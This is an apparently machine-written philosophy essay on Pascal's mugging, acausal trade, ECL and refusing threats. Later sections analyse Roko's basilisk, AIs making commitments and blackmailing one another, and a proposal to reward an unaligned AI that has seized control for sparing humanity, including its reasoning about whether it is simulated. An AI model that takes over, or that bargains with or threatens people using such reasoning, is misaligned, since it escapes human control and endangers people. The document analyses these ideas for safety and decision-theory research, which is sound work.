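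A penalty would be appropriate if you influenced far more agents than influenced you. Suppose you thought a billion agents followed your choices while you followed nobody's, and that each agent could follow only one leader. At most about one agent in a billion could be such a leader, so you would need strong evidence that you were one. Acausal trade can raise a similar doubt. If a distant trader picks one partner at random from a billion candidates, your chance of being picked is one in a billion, however much she offers.

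A critic could instead apply a penalty to the number of correlated agents, giving larger numbers lower probabilities. Some such penalty is unavoidable, because your probabilities for all the possible numbers must add up to one. If you gave every large number N a probability of at least 1/N, the total would be infinite. Probabilities that fall as 1/N² have a finite total but still make the expected number of agents infinite, so they must on the whole fall faster than that for the expected number to be finite. This limits how much weight you can give to ever larger universes, but it allows a good chance of a billion or a trillion agents. Cosmology can provide evidence about such numbers, whereas the mugger offers only his word.

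### Not knowing whether the effects are good

The arguments about evil twins rest on the assumption that you can assign an exact probability to most of your twins sharing your values, but perhaps you can't. You may have several reasons to think an act's distant effects are good and several to think they are bad, with no principled way to weigh them. Philosophers call this complex cluelessness. One way to represent it is to give the act a range of expected values instead of a single one.

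Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that acausal influence matters. If it does, the expected value of some act lies anywhere between −5 × 10⁵⁰ and 10⁵¹. If it doesn't, the act has only its ordinary causal effects, worth 10²⁰. Weighting these values by their probabilities gives an overall range from about −5 × 10⁴⁹ to 10⁵⁰. The causal benefit is huge by any normal standard, but it barely changes either end of the range. To be sure that the act is worthwhile, you would need a credence in acausal influence below about one in 5 × 10³⁰. The calculation assumes that value has the same scale whichever decision theory is correct, as MacAskill and colleagues propose.

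If the acausal effects cancelled exactly, their expected value would be zero, and the causal benefit of 10²⁰ would decide whether to act. If you are clueless about them, their expected value has a range that runs from terrible to wonderful. Suppose you may call an act better only when it is better throughout that range. Then you can't say that this act is better or worse than doing nothing, and doubling the causal benefit wouldn't change that.

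One response is to insist on exact probabilities, however rough. If you took the middle of the range, the act would have an acausal value of 2.5 × 10⁵⁰ and an overall value of 2.5 × 10⁴⁹, so you should perform it. An exact estimate of the acausal value that was close to zero would be suspicious, because the effect of even slight evidence in either direction is multiplied by the number of correlated agents. This view always gives you an answer, but the answer may depend on evidence so weak that you would ignore it anywhere else.

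Supporters of ECL admit that cluelessness is a real worry but deny that it is a special problem for them. They argue that if acausal influence is real, everything you do has unpredictable acausal effects, even an act you choose for purely causal reasons, such as improving the welfare of farm animals. They are right that you can't escape the problem by leaving these effects out of your calculation, since they will occur anyway. But their reply shows only that cluelessness may be no worse a problem for cooperation than for the alternatives. An objector could accept this and conclude that nobody has good reasons for doing anything in particular.

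She might instead gamble that there is no acausal influence, since only then can she see that helping the animals is good. If there is such influence, she has no idea what to do. Supporters of ECL dislike this gamble because, by the same principle, she would have to assume whatever makes her choices easy in many other cases, such as that her acts have no large and unpredictable causal effects on the far future. In the example, she would also be acting on a benefit of 10²⁰ while conceding a 10% chance that acausal influence matters, in which case the act might do far more harm than that, or far more good.

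The width of the range depends on the act, however. You probably have no idea whether the acausal effects of taking a particular job are good. A broad policy of helping other agents get more of what they want is easier to judge, because most agents would rather have more resources than fewer, and similar reasoners who adopted the same policy would probably help you. Some agents would use the resources in ways you find terrible, so even this policy's range might include losses. To consider the policy worthwhile, you need some confidence that the harm will be smaller than the benefit, which is a weaker assumption than knowing what any particular partner wants.

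## Threats and the policy of refusing to pay

You might keep your wallet because the mugger's story is too improbable to act on, or because paying would encourage people to make such demands. Either reason can apply without the other. Suppose a thief has taken a hospital's only ventilator and will almost certainly return it in exchange for your wallet. The chance of saving a life is high, but paying shows him that stealing ventilators works. Now suppose you read on a plaque in the desert that burning a banknote there will save a quadrillion people. Burning it encourages no one, because nobody collects the money or finds out, but the chance that it saves anybody is tiny.

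The only objection that applies to every tiny chance is its low probability. Paying muggers may encourage more of them, but looking for asteroids doesn't make asteroids more common. Someone who refuses muggers purely because of incentives therefore needs another reason to reject a long shot that nobody is offering.

Incentives may not be enough to justify refusing the mugger. Bostrom's mugger promises a benefit, so the worry is that paying him will attract liars. Pascal expected to gain 100 days in exchange for a wallet worth one day. Suppose a reputation for paying would attract 200 more muggers, all liars he couldn't tell apart from the first. Paying everyone would cost him 201 days for an expected gain of 100, so he should refuse them all. But if the first mugger promises ten times as much, the expected gain rises to 1,000 days and paying is worthwhile again.

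### The spell and the snow

In *Waging War on Pascal's Mugger*, Kaczmarek argues that you can reject muggings without rejecting fanaticism. He compares two offers. In Mugger, a shifty man asks for your pocket change and promises to cast a spell that will save a quadrillion people in another dimension. In Moonshot, a warlord is withholding medicine that would save millions of children. For your pocket change, she promises to release it if it snows in Los Angeles at dawn seven days from now. Kaczmarek stipulates that the offers have the same expected value, yet he would refuse the man's and accept the warlord's.

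Kaczmarek explains the difference by how outlandish each rescue would be. Snow in Los Angeles is rare but fits our understanding of the world, whereas a successful spell would force us to scrap that understanding. He first considers letting people ignore any outcome that departs far enough from their model of the world, but this fails when they are unsure which model is right. Suppose switching on a device would destroy the world if string theory is true and do nothing if a rival theory is true. Destruction is outlandish according to the rival theory, but if you think the two theories equally likely, you obviously shouldn't switch the device on. Kaczmarek therefore calls an outcome outlandish only if you think the models in which it occurs are very unlikely, even taken together. On his view, you may ignore such outcomes but must count ordinary long shots in full.

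This stops the mugger from winning by naming a bigger number, because a big enough promise requires magic. But it doesn't prevent fraud. Kaczmarek admits that the warlord could take the money and dump the medicine in the ocean.

Incentives don't explain his two verdicts, since both strangers make a demand. Someone who cared only about incentives might well refuse the warlord first, because she is actually withholding medicine. Most people would also walk past the plaque in the desert, even though burning a banknote there would reward nobody. Kaczmarek is right to look for another explanation.

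But Kaczmarek's cases don't show that outlandishness explains his verdicts. He says we find the two rescues about equally credible, which conflicts with their having the same expected value. If the medicine would save 10 million children, the spell must be 100 million times less likely to work than the snow is to fall. Someone who ignores chances below a threshold could reach both verdicts by setting the threshold between those two probabilities. A fairer test would give the spell and the snow the same one-in-a-million chance of saving the same 10 million children. It is then much harder to see why you should pay for one chance and not the other.

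His principle also needs its own threshold, because someone must decide how little credence a model must have before it can be ignored. And it defends only a restricted form of fanaticism. A fanatic who adopts it will pursue very unlikely gains within the physics she takes seriously, but she may ignore Wilkinson's positronium computers if they require physics she hardly believes.

Kaczmarek himself raises a further problem with letting people choose whether to ignore outlandish outcomes. Suppose two outlandish bets are equally unlikely to pay off, and the first pays twice as much. You could ignore the first prize, count the second, and choose the worse bet. He suggests that forbidding people to gamble on outlandish outcomes would solve this. It would if the bets cost something, since you would decline both. But if they are free, ignoring both prizes leaves you with no reason to prefer the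 larger.

Acausal cooperation doesn't clearly count as outlandish. Several serious theories in physics imply a very large universe. Supporters and opponents of EDT can agree on every physical fact and still disagree about how to choose, so EDT isn't a model of the world. To dismiss acausal gains, a critic would have to extend Kaczmarek's principle to theories of rational choice, and even then the principle would help only someone who gives EDT hardly any credence.

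### Why a threat needs someone who will pay

The argument from incentives is stronger when the person making the demand can predict how you will respond. Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), describe a blackmailer with information that would cost both her and her victim $1 million if it came out. She has a program that will publish it unless the victim sends her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she can't stop the program once she starts it.

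| | You would pay | You would refuse |
|---|---|---|
| She starts the program | you lose $1,000, she gains $1,000 | you each lose $1 million |
| She leaves you alone | no change | no change |

If she cares only about her expected profit, she will start the program only if she is more than 99.9% sure you will pay. If she predicts perfectly, people who would pay lose $1,000 and people who would refuse lose nothing.

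Soares and Fallenstein give a similar case in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015). A researcher has the source code of an AI that trades on the stock market, and threatens to release a virus that will cost the researcher and the AI $150 million each unless the AI pays $100 million. The threat is profitable in expectation if the AI is more than 60% likely to pay. The AI could therefore deter it without refusing every time, which is the idea behind *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them*. If the AI pays at random slightly less than 60% of the time, the researcher expects to lose money by making the threat. If the researcher makes it anyway, the AI still has a better than even chance of avoiding the larger loss.

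Once the blackmailer has started her program, CDT and EDT both recommend paying, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1 million. Functional decision theory recommends refusing. It compares what would happen under each answer your decision procedure could give, and if that procedure led to refusal, the blackmailer would probably have left you alone.

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* points out that everyone agrees you should commit in advance to refusing if you can. The dispute is about what to do if you haven't committed and now face the threat. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, finds it "insane" to accept ruin when you could escape it by paying a blackmailer $1 once. He thinks it irrelevant that refusers face fewer threats, because you can no longer choose not to face this one. He concedes that neither side can prove its judgement from neutral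 premises.

Schwarz also notes that a causal decision theorist can protect herself by caring about something besides money. If she is proud enough to prefer mutual ruin to submitting, refusing is the best option by her own standards. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (2020) suggests that an AI could do this deliberately, by publicly changing its goals so that giving in to blackmail would itself be very bad for it. The benefits of a settled refusal therefore don't depend on functional decision theory.

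Evidential decision theorists have an extra reason to want such a policy. In another case from Yudkowsky and Soares, you hear a rumour that your house has termites, which would cost you $1 million. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether it is true. She then sends you a letter asking for $1,000, but only if there are no termites and you will pay, or there are termites and you won't. Paying after you get the letter is therefore conclusive evidence that your house is sound, so an evidential decision theorist pays, even though paying doesn't change whether there are termites. If the chance of termites is 1%, people who would pay lose $10,990 on average, and people who would refuse lose $10,000.

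### When refusing does not prevent the threat

A blackmailer who predicts badly may threaten people who will refuse. The next table uses the earlier $1,000 demand and assumes that she always threatens people who would pay.

| Chance that she threatens a refuser | Average loss for people who pay | Average loss for people who refuse |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1,000 | $0 |
| 0.09% | $1,000 | $900 |
| 0.11% | $1,000 | $1,100 |
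| 1% | $1,000 | $10,000 |

Refusing is the better policy only if the chance of error is below the demand divided by the threatened harm, which here is 0.1%. *Functional Decision Theory* says you should pay if the chance of error is 0.011%, but this looks like a slip for 0.11%, since at 0.011% refusing would cost $110 on average, less than the $1,000 demanded.

The same formula brings back the problem of tiny chances. If a mugger demands one day's happiness and threatens 10¹⁸ days of suffering, refusing is the better policy only if the chance that he will threaten a refuser and carry out the threat is below one in 10¹⁸. Nobody can be that confident that a stranger would foresee the refusal and therefore make no threat. Someone who maximizes expected value without limit can therefore accept that a policy of refusing discourages threats and still feel compelled to pay.

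Deterrence is also weaker if the threat costs little to carry out. If publishing the information cost the blackmailer only $1, she would profit from threatening anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of paying.

The other side may also have acted before you could adopt a policy. In a second version of the stock market case, the researcher copies the AI's original code before the AI can commit to refusing. An AI that follows CDT won't commit afterward, because it can't change what the researcher finds in the old copy. If it is sure that the researcher will expect it to pay, it would even spend $49 million to avoid committing to refuse, since refusing would cost it $150 million and paying would cost $100 million. An AI that treats its decision as logically linked to what the copy would do can still commit to refusing, and the researcher can foresee this from the code.

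*The Commitment Races problem* describes what may happen when both sides can commit. In a game of chicken, the first driver to throw out her steering wheel wins, because the other then does best to swerve. Both drivers therefore have a reason to hurry, and if both throw out their wheels without seeing the other do it, they crash. Something similar can happen when a person with a policy of refusing to pay meets a threatener who has irrevocably promised to punish refusers without first considering whether that person is one. Yudkowsky expects superintelligences to avoid such races, but a commenter on *Is it possible for all possible priors to converge on optimal behavior* disagrees.

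Some dangers don't respond to incentives. If a boulder is rolling towards you, you should get out of its way, since moving won't bring more boulders. A comment on *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* distinguishes natural boulders from agents who have made themselves equally unstoppable because they expect you to move. Getting out of their way does encourage others to copy them, but you may not be able to tell which kind you face. Schwarz adds that someone might punish people just for following functional decision theory, and then following it would only make things worse.

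### Threats from imagined agents

In an acausal threat, an agent who can't contact you would harm you if you didn't do what you imagine it wants. The best-known example is Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that the user Roko posted on the blog Less Wrong in 2010. He argued that a powerful future AI might punish people who had imagined it but had not helped to create it, and concluded that nobody should build such an AI. According to *Roko's basilisk*, most people who discussed the argument on Less Wrong rejected it.

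One objection is that the AI would have no motive to carry out the punishment, because by the time it existed, punishing people would use up resources without changing what they had done. Yudkowsky considers this the most obvious obstacle, but he acknowledges that it relies on causal reasoning, which supporters of acausal trade reject. The same reasoning would stop Ben from carving statues for Ana, since his carving can't cause her to plant a garden. A supporter of acausal trade therefore needs a different answer to Roko.

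Yudkowsky's other answer is that humans don't know enough for the threat to work. The AI would do best if people believed it would punish them but it never used any resources to do it. It would have a reason to follow through only if people could tell a real threat from a bluff and would comply only with a real one. That requires detailed knowledge of how the AI reasons, which Yudkowsky thinks nobody on Earth has. *Worrying less about acausal extortion* likewise says that vaguely imagining a future AI is very different from simulating it closely enough to make a deal with it.

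The policy argument also applies to acausal threats. Yudkowsky recommends accepting beneficial acausal trades and ignoring acausal blackmail, because a threatener gains nothing from people who ignore it. Someone still worried about a slight chance of punishment has no evident reason to think that complying would reduce it, since one can just as easily imagine an agent who punishes those who comply. These arguments are strongest for humans. A commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* agrees that such threats probably don't work on people, but worries that advanced AIs might know enough about one another for the threats to work on them.

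### Whether trade escapes the objection

Giving in to a threat leaves you worse off than if the threatener had never thought of you, and a reputation for giving in attracts more threats. Trade leaves both partners better off than if they had ignored each other, and a reputation for trading attracts offers. For example, if agents like Ana reliably plant gardens for those who would carve statues in return, agents like Ben have more reason to carve. Incentives therefore favour this kind of trade, and they give even less reason to object to ECL, in which nobody makes a demand.

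The line between a trade and a threat isn't always clear. Suppose Ben would have carved ten statues for his own pleasure, but decides to carve them only if Ana plants a garden. This is a threat compared with what he would have done had he never considered her, but an offer compared with his doing nothing. *The Commitment Races problem* gives the example of two AIs that have each committed to punishing bullies. One counts demanding more than the Nash bargaining solution as bullying, while the other uses a different formula for a fair division. Each sees the other's reasonable request as bullying, and they end up at war.

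Even a trade that benefits both sides can encourage bad behaviour if the terms are unfair. Suppose cooperation would create 10 units of value and Ben insists on keeping 8. If Ana always accepts, she gives partners like Ben a reason to insist on 8. If she accepts slightly less than five eighths of the time, he expects slightly less than the 5 units he would get from an equal split. Her refusals lose her some worthwhile trades, so a realistic estimate of her gain should be lower, but she still has reason to trade.

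The objection from small probability remains, because Ben's good intentions don't make him more likely to exist or to predict Ana correctly. If her chance of an acausal gain was one in 20,000 before she considered incentives, and she had already allowed for bad terms, the chance hasn't changed. It is still below Buffon's threshold, so by that standard she should ignore it. But if she hesitated only because she feared rewarding extortion, she no longer has a reason to hesitate.

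## How much effort each view would justify

Even if you decide an acausal gain is worth pursuing, you still have to decide how much to give up for it. You might want to spend a weekend reading about ECL but not your whole life. For someone who maximizes expected value, an act is worthwhile only if εG exceeds C, where ε is the chance of success, G is the gain, and C is what you give up. The break-even chance is therefore C/G, and ε has to be higher than that.

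### Three acts of rising cost

Suppose the possible gain is two million happy days, as in earlier examples, and you lose one happy day for each working day you give up. A career lasts 10,000 working days, or about 40 years. The table compares three cases. In each case, the listed act is the only way to get a chance of the gain.

| Act | Cost in days | Break-even chance | Expected result if the chance is 1 in 20,000 |
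|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours of study | 2 | 1 in 1 million | gain of 98 days |
| Promising a thousandth of your future working days | 10 | 1 in 200,000 | gain of 90 days |
| A whole career | 10,000 | 1 in 200 | loss of 9,900 days |

A one-in-20,000 chance is enough to justify the study or the promise, but justifying a career would require either the chance or the gain to be more than 100 times larger.

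Reading about distant agents probably won't get you anything from them, but it may help you decide whether to do more. Suppose you could get the gain only by devoting your career to it, and two days of study have a one-in-1,000 chance of raising your estimate of success from one in 20,000 to one in 50. The career would then have an expected value of 40,000 days and take 10,000. A one-in-1,000 chance of that 30,000-day net gain is worth 30 days, so the two days of reading are justified even though the career isn't yet.

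The right amount of effort also depends on how the gain grows with the work. If the gain grew in exact proportion, the break-even chance would be the same for one day as for 10,000, and an expected value maximizer would spend either her whole career on it or no time at all. More plausibly, each extra day adds less than the one before. Suppose x days of work have a one-in-20,000 chance of bringing 2 million × √x happy days. The expected net gain is then 100√x − x, which is highest at 2,500 days, a quarter of a career. If the chance is really one in 200,000, the best amount is only 25 days, so a tenfold error in the chance changes the best amount of work a hundredfold. If the chance stays at one in 20,000 but you could spend each day on something else worth ten happy days, the best amount is also 25 days. A good bet may therefore deserve only a small stake, as with the lottery tickets that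 Abrams and Garibaldi studied.

### What each view would advise

People who disagree about acausal gains often disagree about both the chance of a gain and the rule for acting on that chance. In the next table, the gain is still two million days. The defender of ECL thinks the chance of getting it is one in 10. The hedger agrees that the chance is one in 10 if acausal influence matters, but thinks there is only a 1% probability that it does, which makes the hedger's overall chance one in 1,000.

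| View | Chance of the gain | Study | Promise | Career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discounter with Buffon's threshold | 1 in 20,000, counted as zero | no | no | no |
| Expected value maximizer | 1 in 20,000 | yes | yes | no |
| Defender of ECL | 1 in 10 | yes | yes | yes |
| Hedger | 1 in 1,000 | yes | yes | no |

The hedger would need a credence above 5% to choose the career. A discounter who used Condorcet's lower threshold would agree with the expected value maximizer about all three acts.

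Even with Buffon's threshold, the discounter may have a reason to study. In the example where reading could lead to a career, the chance of learning something important is one in 1,000, and the chance of the gain after that is one in 50. Both are above her threshold, but their product, one in 50,000, is below it. She will therefore study if she judges the reading by whether it might show her a worthwhile career, but not if she judges the whole plan at once.

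The defender's "yes" to a career depends on assuming a very generous gain, worth 200 times the effort put in. The return was only two to one in the earlier example, where a billion agents each spent a day to give strangers two happy days. With that return, the break-even chance is one in two, however much effort the act takes. A defender of ECL who expects ordinary returns therefore can't rely on a small chance of success.

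Supporters of ECL mostly recommend acts that would help many kinds of agents while sacrificing little of what they value themselves, such as taking a more pluralistic view of morality or making future AI systems cooperative. They would leave the details to people who know more. But some think certain promises may be worth making early, because learning more about other civilizations could reduce your acausal influence over them. If so, studying them first could have a drawback besides the time it takes.

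### Published guesses of ECL's importance

Three researchers have put numbers on how much ECL matters. All the numbers are guesses, and they measure different things.

Lukas Finnveden estimates that ECL makes the case for working on AI systems that benefit other value systems 1.5 to 10 times stronger. He doesn't estimate how strong the case is without ECL. Suppose a year of this work is worth 10 units without ECL, and a year of some other work is worth 30. ECL would raise the value of the first to between 15 and 100 units, so the other work would be the better choice at the low end of his estimate but not at the high end.

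Oesterheld guesses that acting on ECL is about as good for his values as ignoring it and having 1.5 to 5 times the resources. He is comparing a universe where everyone who faces a decision like his acts on ECL, whatever their values, with one where none of them do but those who share his values get the extra resources. Five times the resources needn't produce five times the value. If value grows with the square root of resources, his range corresponds to about 1.2 to 2.2 times the value.

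Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, compared ECL with alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals we intend. He imagined an angel who could tell us everything we need to know about either ECL or alignment, and guessed that the first would be worth 5 to 10% as much as the second. Two of his inputs were that building the kind of AI that ECL recommends might be 20% as good as building an aligned one, and that the work might be 20% as tractable. The first figure was an average, with a reasonable chance that the true value was close to 0% or 100%. Multiplying the two inputs gives 4%, but he later said that both seemed too low. If each were 40%, the product would be 16%.

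None of these guesses relies on a tiny chance of gain. Christiano allows a reasonable chance that ECL matters enormously, and the other two give moderate multiples for people who already take it seriously. We also can't tell from these guesses how many hours anyone should spend. The angel's answers might be worth 10% as much as a solution to alignment, but someone could easily spend a year looking for them and find none.

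### Paying an AI to spare humanity

One proposed acausal trade requires a sacrifice so small that even a modest reward could outweigh it. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* (2024), David Matolcsi considers an AI that has taken over the world and doesn't care about people. He suggests that if humanity instead builds a safe superintelligence and comes to control much of the universe, it should simulate many societies on the verge of building advanced AI. If an AI takes over in one of these simulations and commits to leaving the humans on Earth alone for at least a billion years, the simulators give it 10 planets in the real universe. If it harms the humans, or first tries to find out whether it is in a simulation, it gets at most a server to run on.

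An AI that really has taken over can't tell whether it is in one of the simulations. By sparing humanity, it loses one planet if its world is real and receives 10 from the simulators if its world is simulated. If it values every planet equally and assigns probability s to getting the reward, it should spare us when 10s is greater than 1 − s, or when s is above one in 11.

By leaving the Earth alone, an AI might give up more than a planet. Covering the Earth with factories could let it start colonizing space sooner, and galaxies are moving out of reach. Matolcsi cites the philosopher Toby Ord's calculation that one five-billionth of the reachable universe is lost this way each year. Allowing for rival alien civilizations, Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one hundred-millionth of its resources. The simulators could offer the AI more to make up for this loss.

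| What the AI gives up | What it gets if the simulators reward it | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 planet | 10 planets | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 100 million of the universe | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 100 million of the universe | 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in 100,000 |

An AI would lose vastly more from a year's delay than from giving up a planet, but the break-even chance in the first two rows is the same because the reward is 10 times the loss in both. A small loss therefore isn't enough to make the trade attractive, nor can we call it a mugging just because the chance of a reward is small. An AI that cares only about its own survival might accept a much lower chance. Suppose sparing us would reduce its chance of surviving in the real world by one in a million, but raise its chance of surviving in a simulation from 25% to 50%. It should then spare us if the chance that it's in such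 a simulation is more than about one in 250,000.

Humanity's promise has a break-even chance too. Suppose we have an even chance of building a safe AI, and would have to give up one ten-millionth of the universe to keep the promise if we succeed. If you value the survival of the people on Earth at a thousandth of everything humanity could achieve in space, the promise is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-10,000 chance of saving them when we fail. If you value their survival at only a trillionth, it isn't worthwhile even if it is certain to save them. Matolcsi accepts that the trade is a bad deal for someone who values planets equally, because we give up 10 to save one. He would still make it because he doesn't want his friends and their children to die. He adds that not everyone has to agree. If the universe were divided equally among people now alive, the shares of 80 of them would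 equal what we would lose from a year's delay.

### Soares's objections

Nate Soares, who had already argued against several plans of this kind, responded at length in the comments on Matolcsi's post. He thinks the simulations add nothing to the plan, because an AI that cares about the outside universe won't be swayed by how many copies of it are in simulations, and one that cares about its copies' experiences would see the plan as a threat and ignore it. He thinks the outcome depends on whether the civilizations that survive can offer enough to save the ones that don't.

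Soares doubts that the branches where humanity succeeds can rescue the ones where it fails, because failures are likely to go together. Under the many-worlds interpretation, humanity's future divides into many branches. Being 50% confident that humanity will build a safe AI doesn't mean that half the branches will. If each branch's outcome is independent, about half succeed and can easily rescue the rest. If the outcomes depend on a shared fact, such as how hard alignment is, then either nearly every branch succeeds or nearly every branch fails, and in the second case there is hardly anyone to rescue the failures. Soares guesses that once we are doomed, the share of branches in which the same people survive is far below one in 2⁷⁵. With so few surviving branches, the survivors couldn't buy a single star for the others even if they gave up everything they had.

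Matolcsi finds this number implausible. Over several years, chance events affect who falls ill, which governments act and how much research gets done. If all of these could hardly change the outcome, he asks, why does Soares work on AI safety instead of buying bednets? Soares answers that he doesn't know whether we are doomed, and that his work matters in the worlds where we aren't. They are partly estimating different things, since Soares's number applies only if we are already doomed, while Matolcsi is asking about our chances from here. Soares grants that a small number of chance events 50 years ago could very likely have changed the result. But he thinks survivors from such distant branches would have a great many doomed populations to save, and might not choose ours.

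Other civilizations could join the scheme as a kind of mutual insurance. Suppose one in 1,000 survives, each survivor spends a millionth of its resources on rescues, and 99.9% of that goes on finding the right AIs and outbidding rivals. Each doomed civilization then has a trillionth of a universe to offer. That would be enough to buy a planet many times over, but a year's delay would take a hundred-millionth of the universe, which is 10,000 times as much. Soares also expects high premiums, correlated failures among these civilizations, and competition from other agents who want something different from our AI.

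Soares had argued that distant simulators couldn't work out which AIs really exist, so they would waste most of their offers on AIs that don't. After the two discussed a bet on the question, he conceded that this argument was wrong. Simulators could wait until a civilization in their own region was about to build a dangerous AI and use that one. As long as an AI can't tell whether it is one of these, it should accept the offer. Soares still thinks that this amounts to aliens buying us, and that they might want us for strange purposes, but he now accepts that the share of buyers who would be keeping an agreement isn't negligible.

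The simulations may matter more than Soares allows if the AI isn't an ideal reasoner. Matolcsi thinks the first AI to take over might follow CDT, in which case it would ignore a purely acausal offer but still care about being in a simulation. Running the simulations would also take few resources compared with the rewards.

A commenter notes that nobody today can bind our descendants to reward the AI. Matolcsi agrees, but thinks people would usually keep a solemn promise that required them to give up so little. Another commenter suggests that the AI, not knowing whether they would keep it, will put the chance at one half. That raises the break-even chance of being in a suitable simulation from one in 11 to one in six. Another objection in the comments is that the AI could run its own simulations after taking over, and reward young AIs for ignoring human offers. Matolcsi expects humans to offer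 more than the AI, since some people would give up many planets to save Earth, while an AI that values planets equally would not.

### How likely is anyone to be trading?

The AI's decision depends heavily on whether advanced civilizations trade acausally. In *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* (2026), Tom Davidson argues that our world is just what a trader would want to simulate, because it will soon be able to make binding deals. A simulation would show who ends up with power, what they value and whether they would trade. Even people who ran the simulation for entertainment could sell this information to traders.

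A commenter replies that we can't be very sure acausal trade happens, because every formal decision theory we could derive it from has serious flaws. The simulators might follow a theory that doesn't recommend trade, we might have nothing they want, or the transaction costs might be too high. Davidson says he isn't very sure either, but thinks you can be confident about trade without solving decision theory, much as you can know that murder is wrong without solving ethics. He adds that some trade through simulations makes sense even under causal decision theory, and that only some powerful agents need to take part. The commenter is wary of such confidence, because decision theorists overlooked important options for half a century.

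They also discuss free-riding. There are too many civilizations for anyone to simulate them all, so traders would have to study a sample and reward civilizations in general. A civilization could then receive rewards without giving any, and if enough did so, trade might collapse. One reply in the same discussion is that if every civilization simulates a million others, each is also simulated a million times on average. Traders could therefore reward only civilizations that reward the ones they simulate. This might be stable once established, but the reply leaves open whether anyone could start it.

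These doubts matter a lot when the reward is only 10 times what the AI gives up. Suppose the AI thinks there is a one-in-two chance each that it is in a simulation, that the simulators trade, and that they want it to spare humans. Its chance of a reward is then one in eight, just enough for it to spare us. If it also thinks there is only a one-in-two chance that they will deliver the reward, the chance falls to one in 16, and they would have to offer more than 15 planets.

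An AI might consider the simulation far less likely than that. Schwarz argues that simulation scenarios have a low probability before we look at any evidence, because they are sceptical scenarios. He compares them with worlds that match ours until today but turn into plum jam tomorrow. There are at least as many of these as orderly worlds, yet we rightly give them negligible credence. If the AI reasons this way, running more simulations may do little to persuade it.

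The simulators could offer a larger reward instead. If the AI had a one-in-a-million chance of receiving it, they would have to offer about a million planets for every planet the AI gave up, which is still a tiny part of a galaxy. An AI that maximizes expected value would accept if it believed they could deliver the reward. But the simulators would be making up for a tiny chance by promising more, as Bostrom's mugger does, and an AI that used Buffon's threshold would refuse any number of planets.
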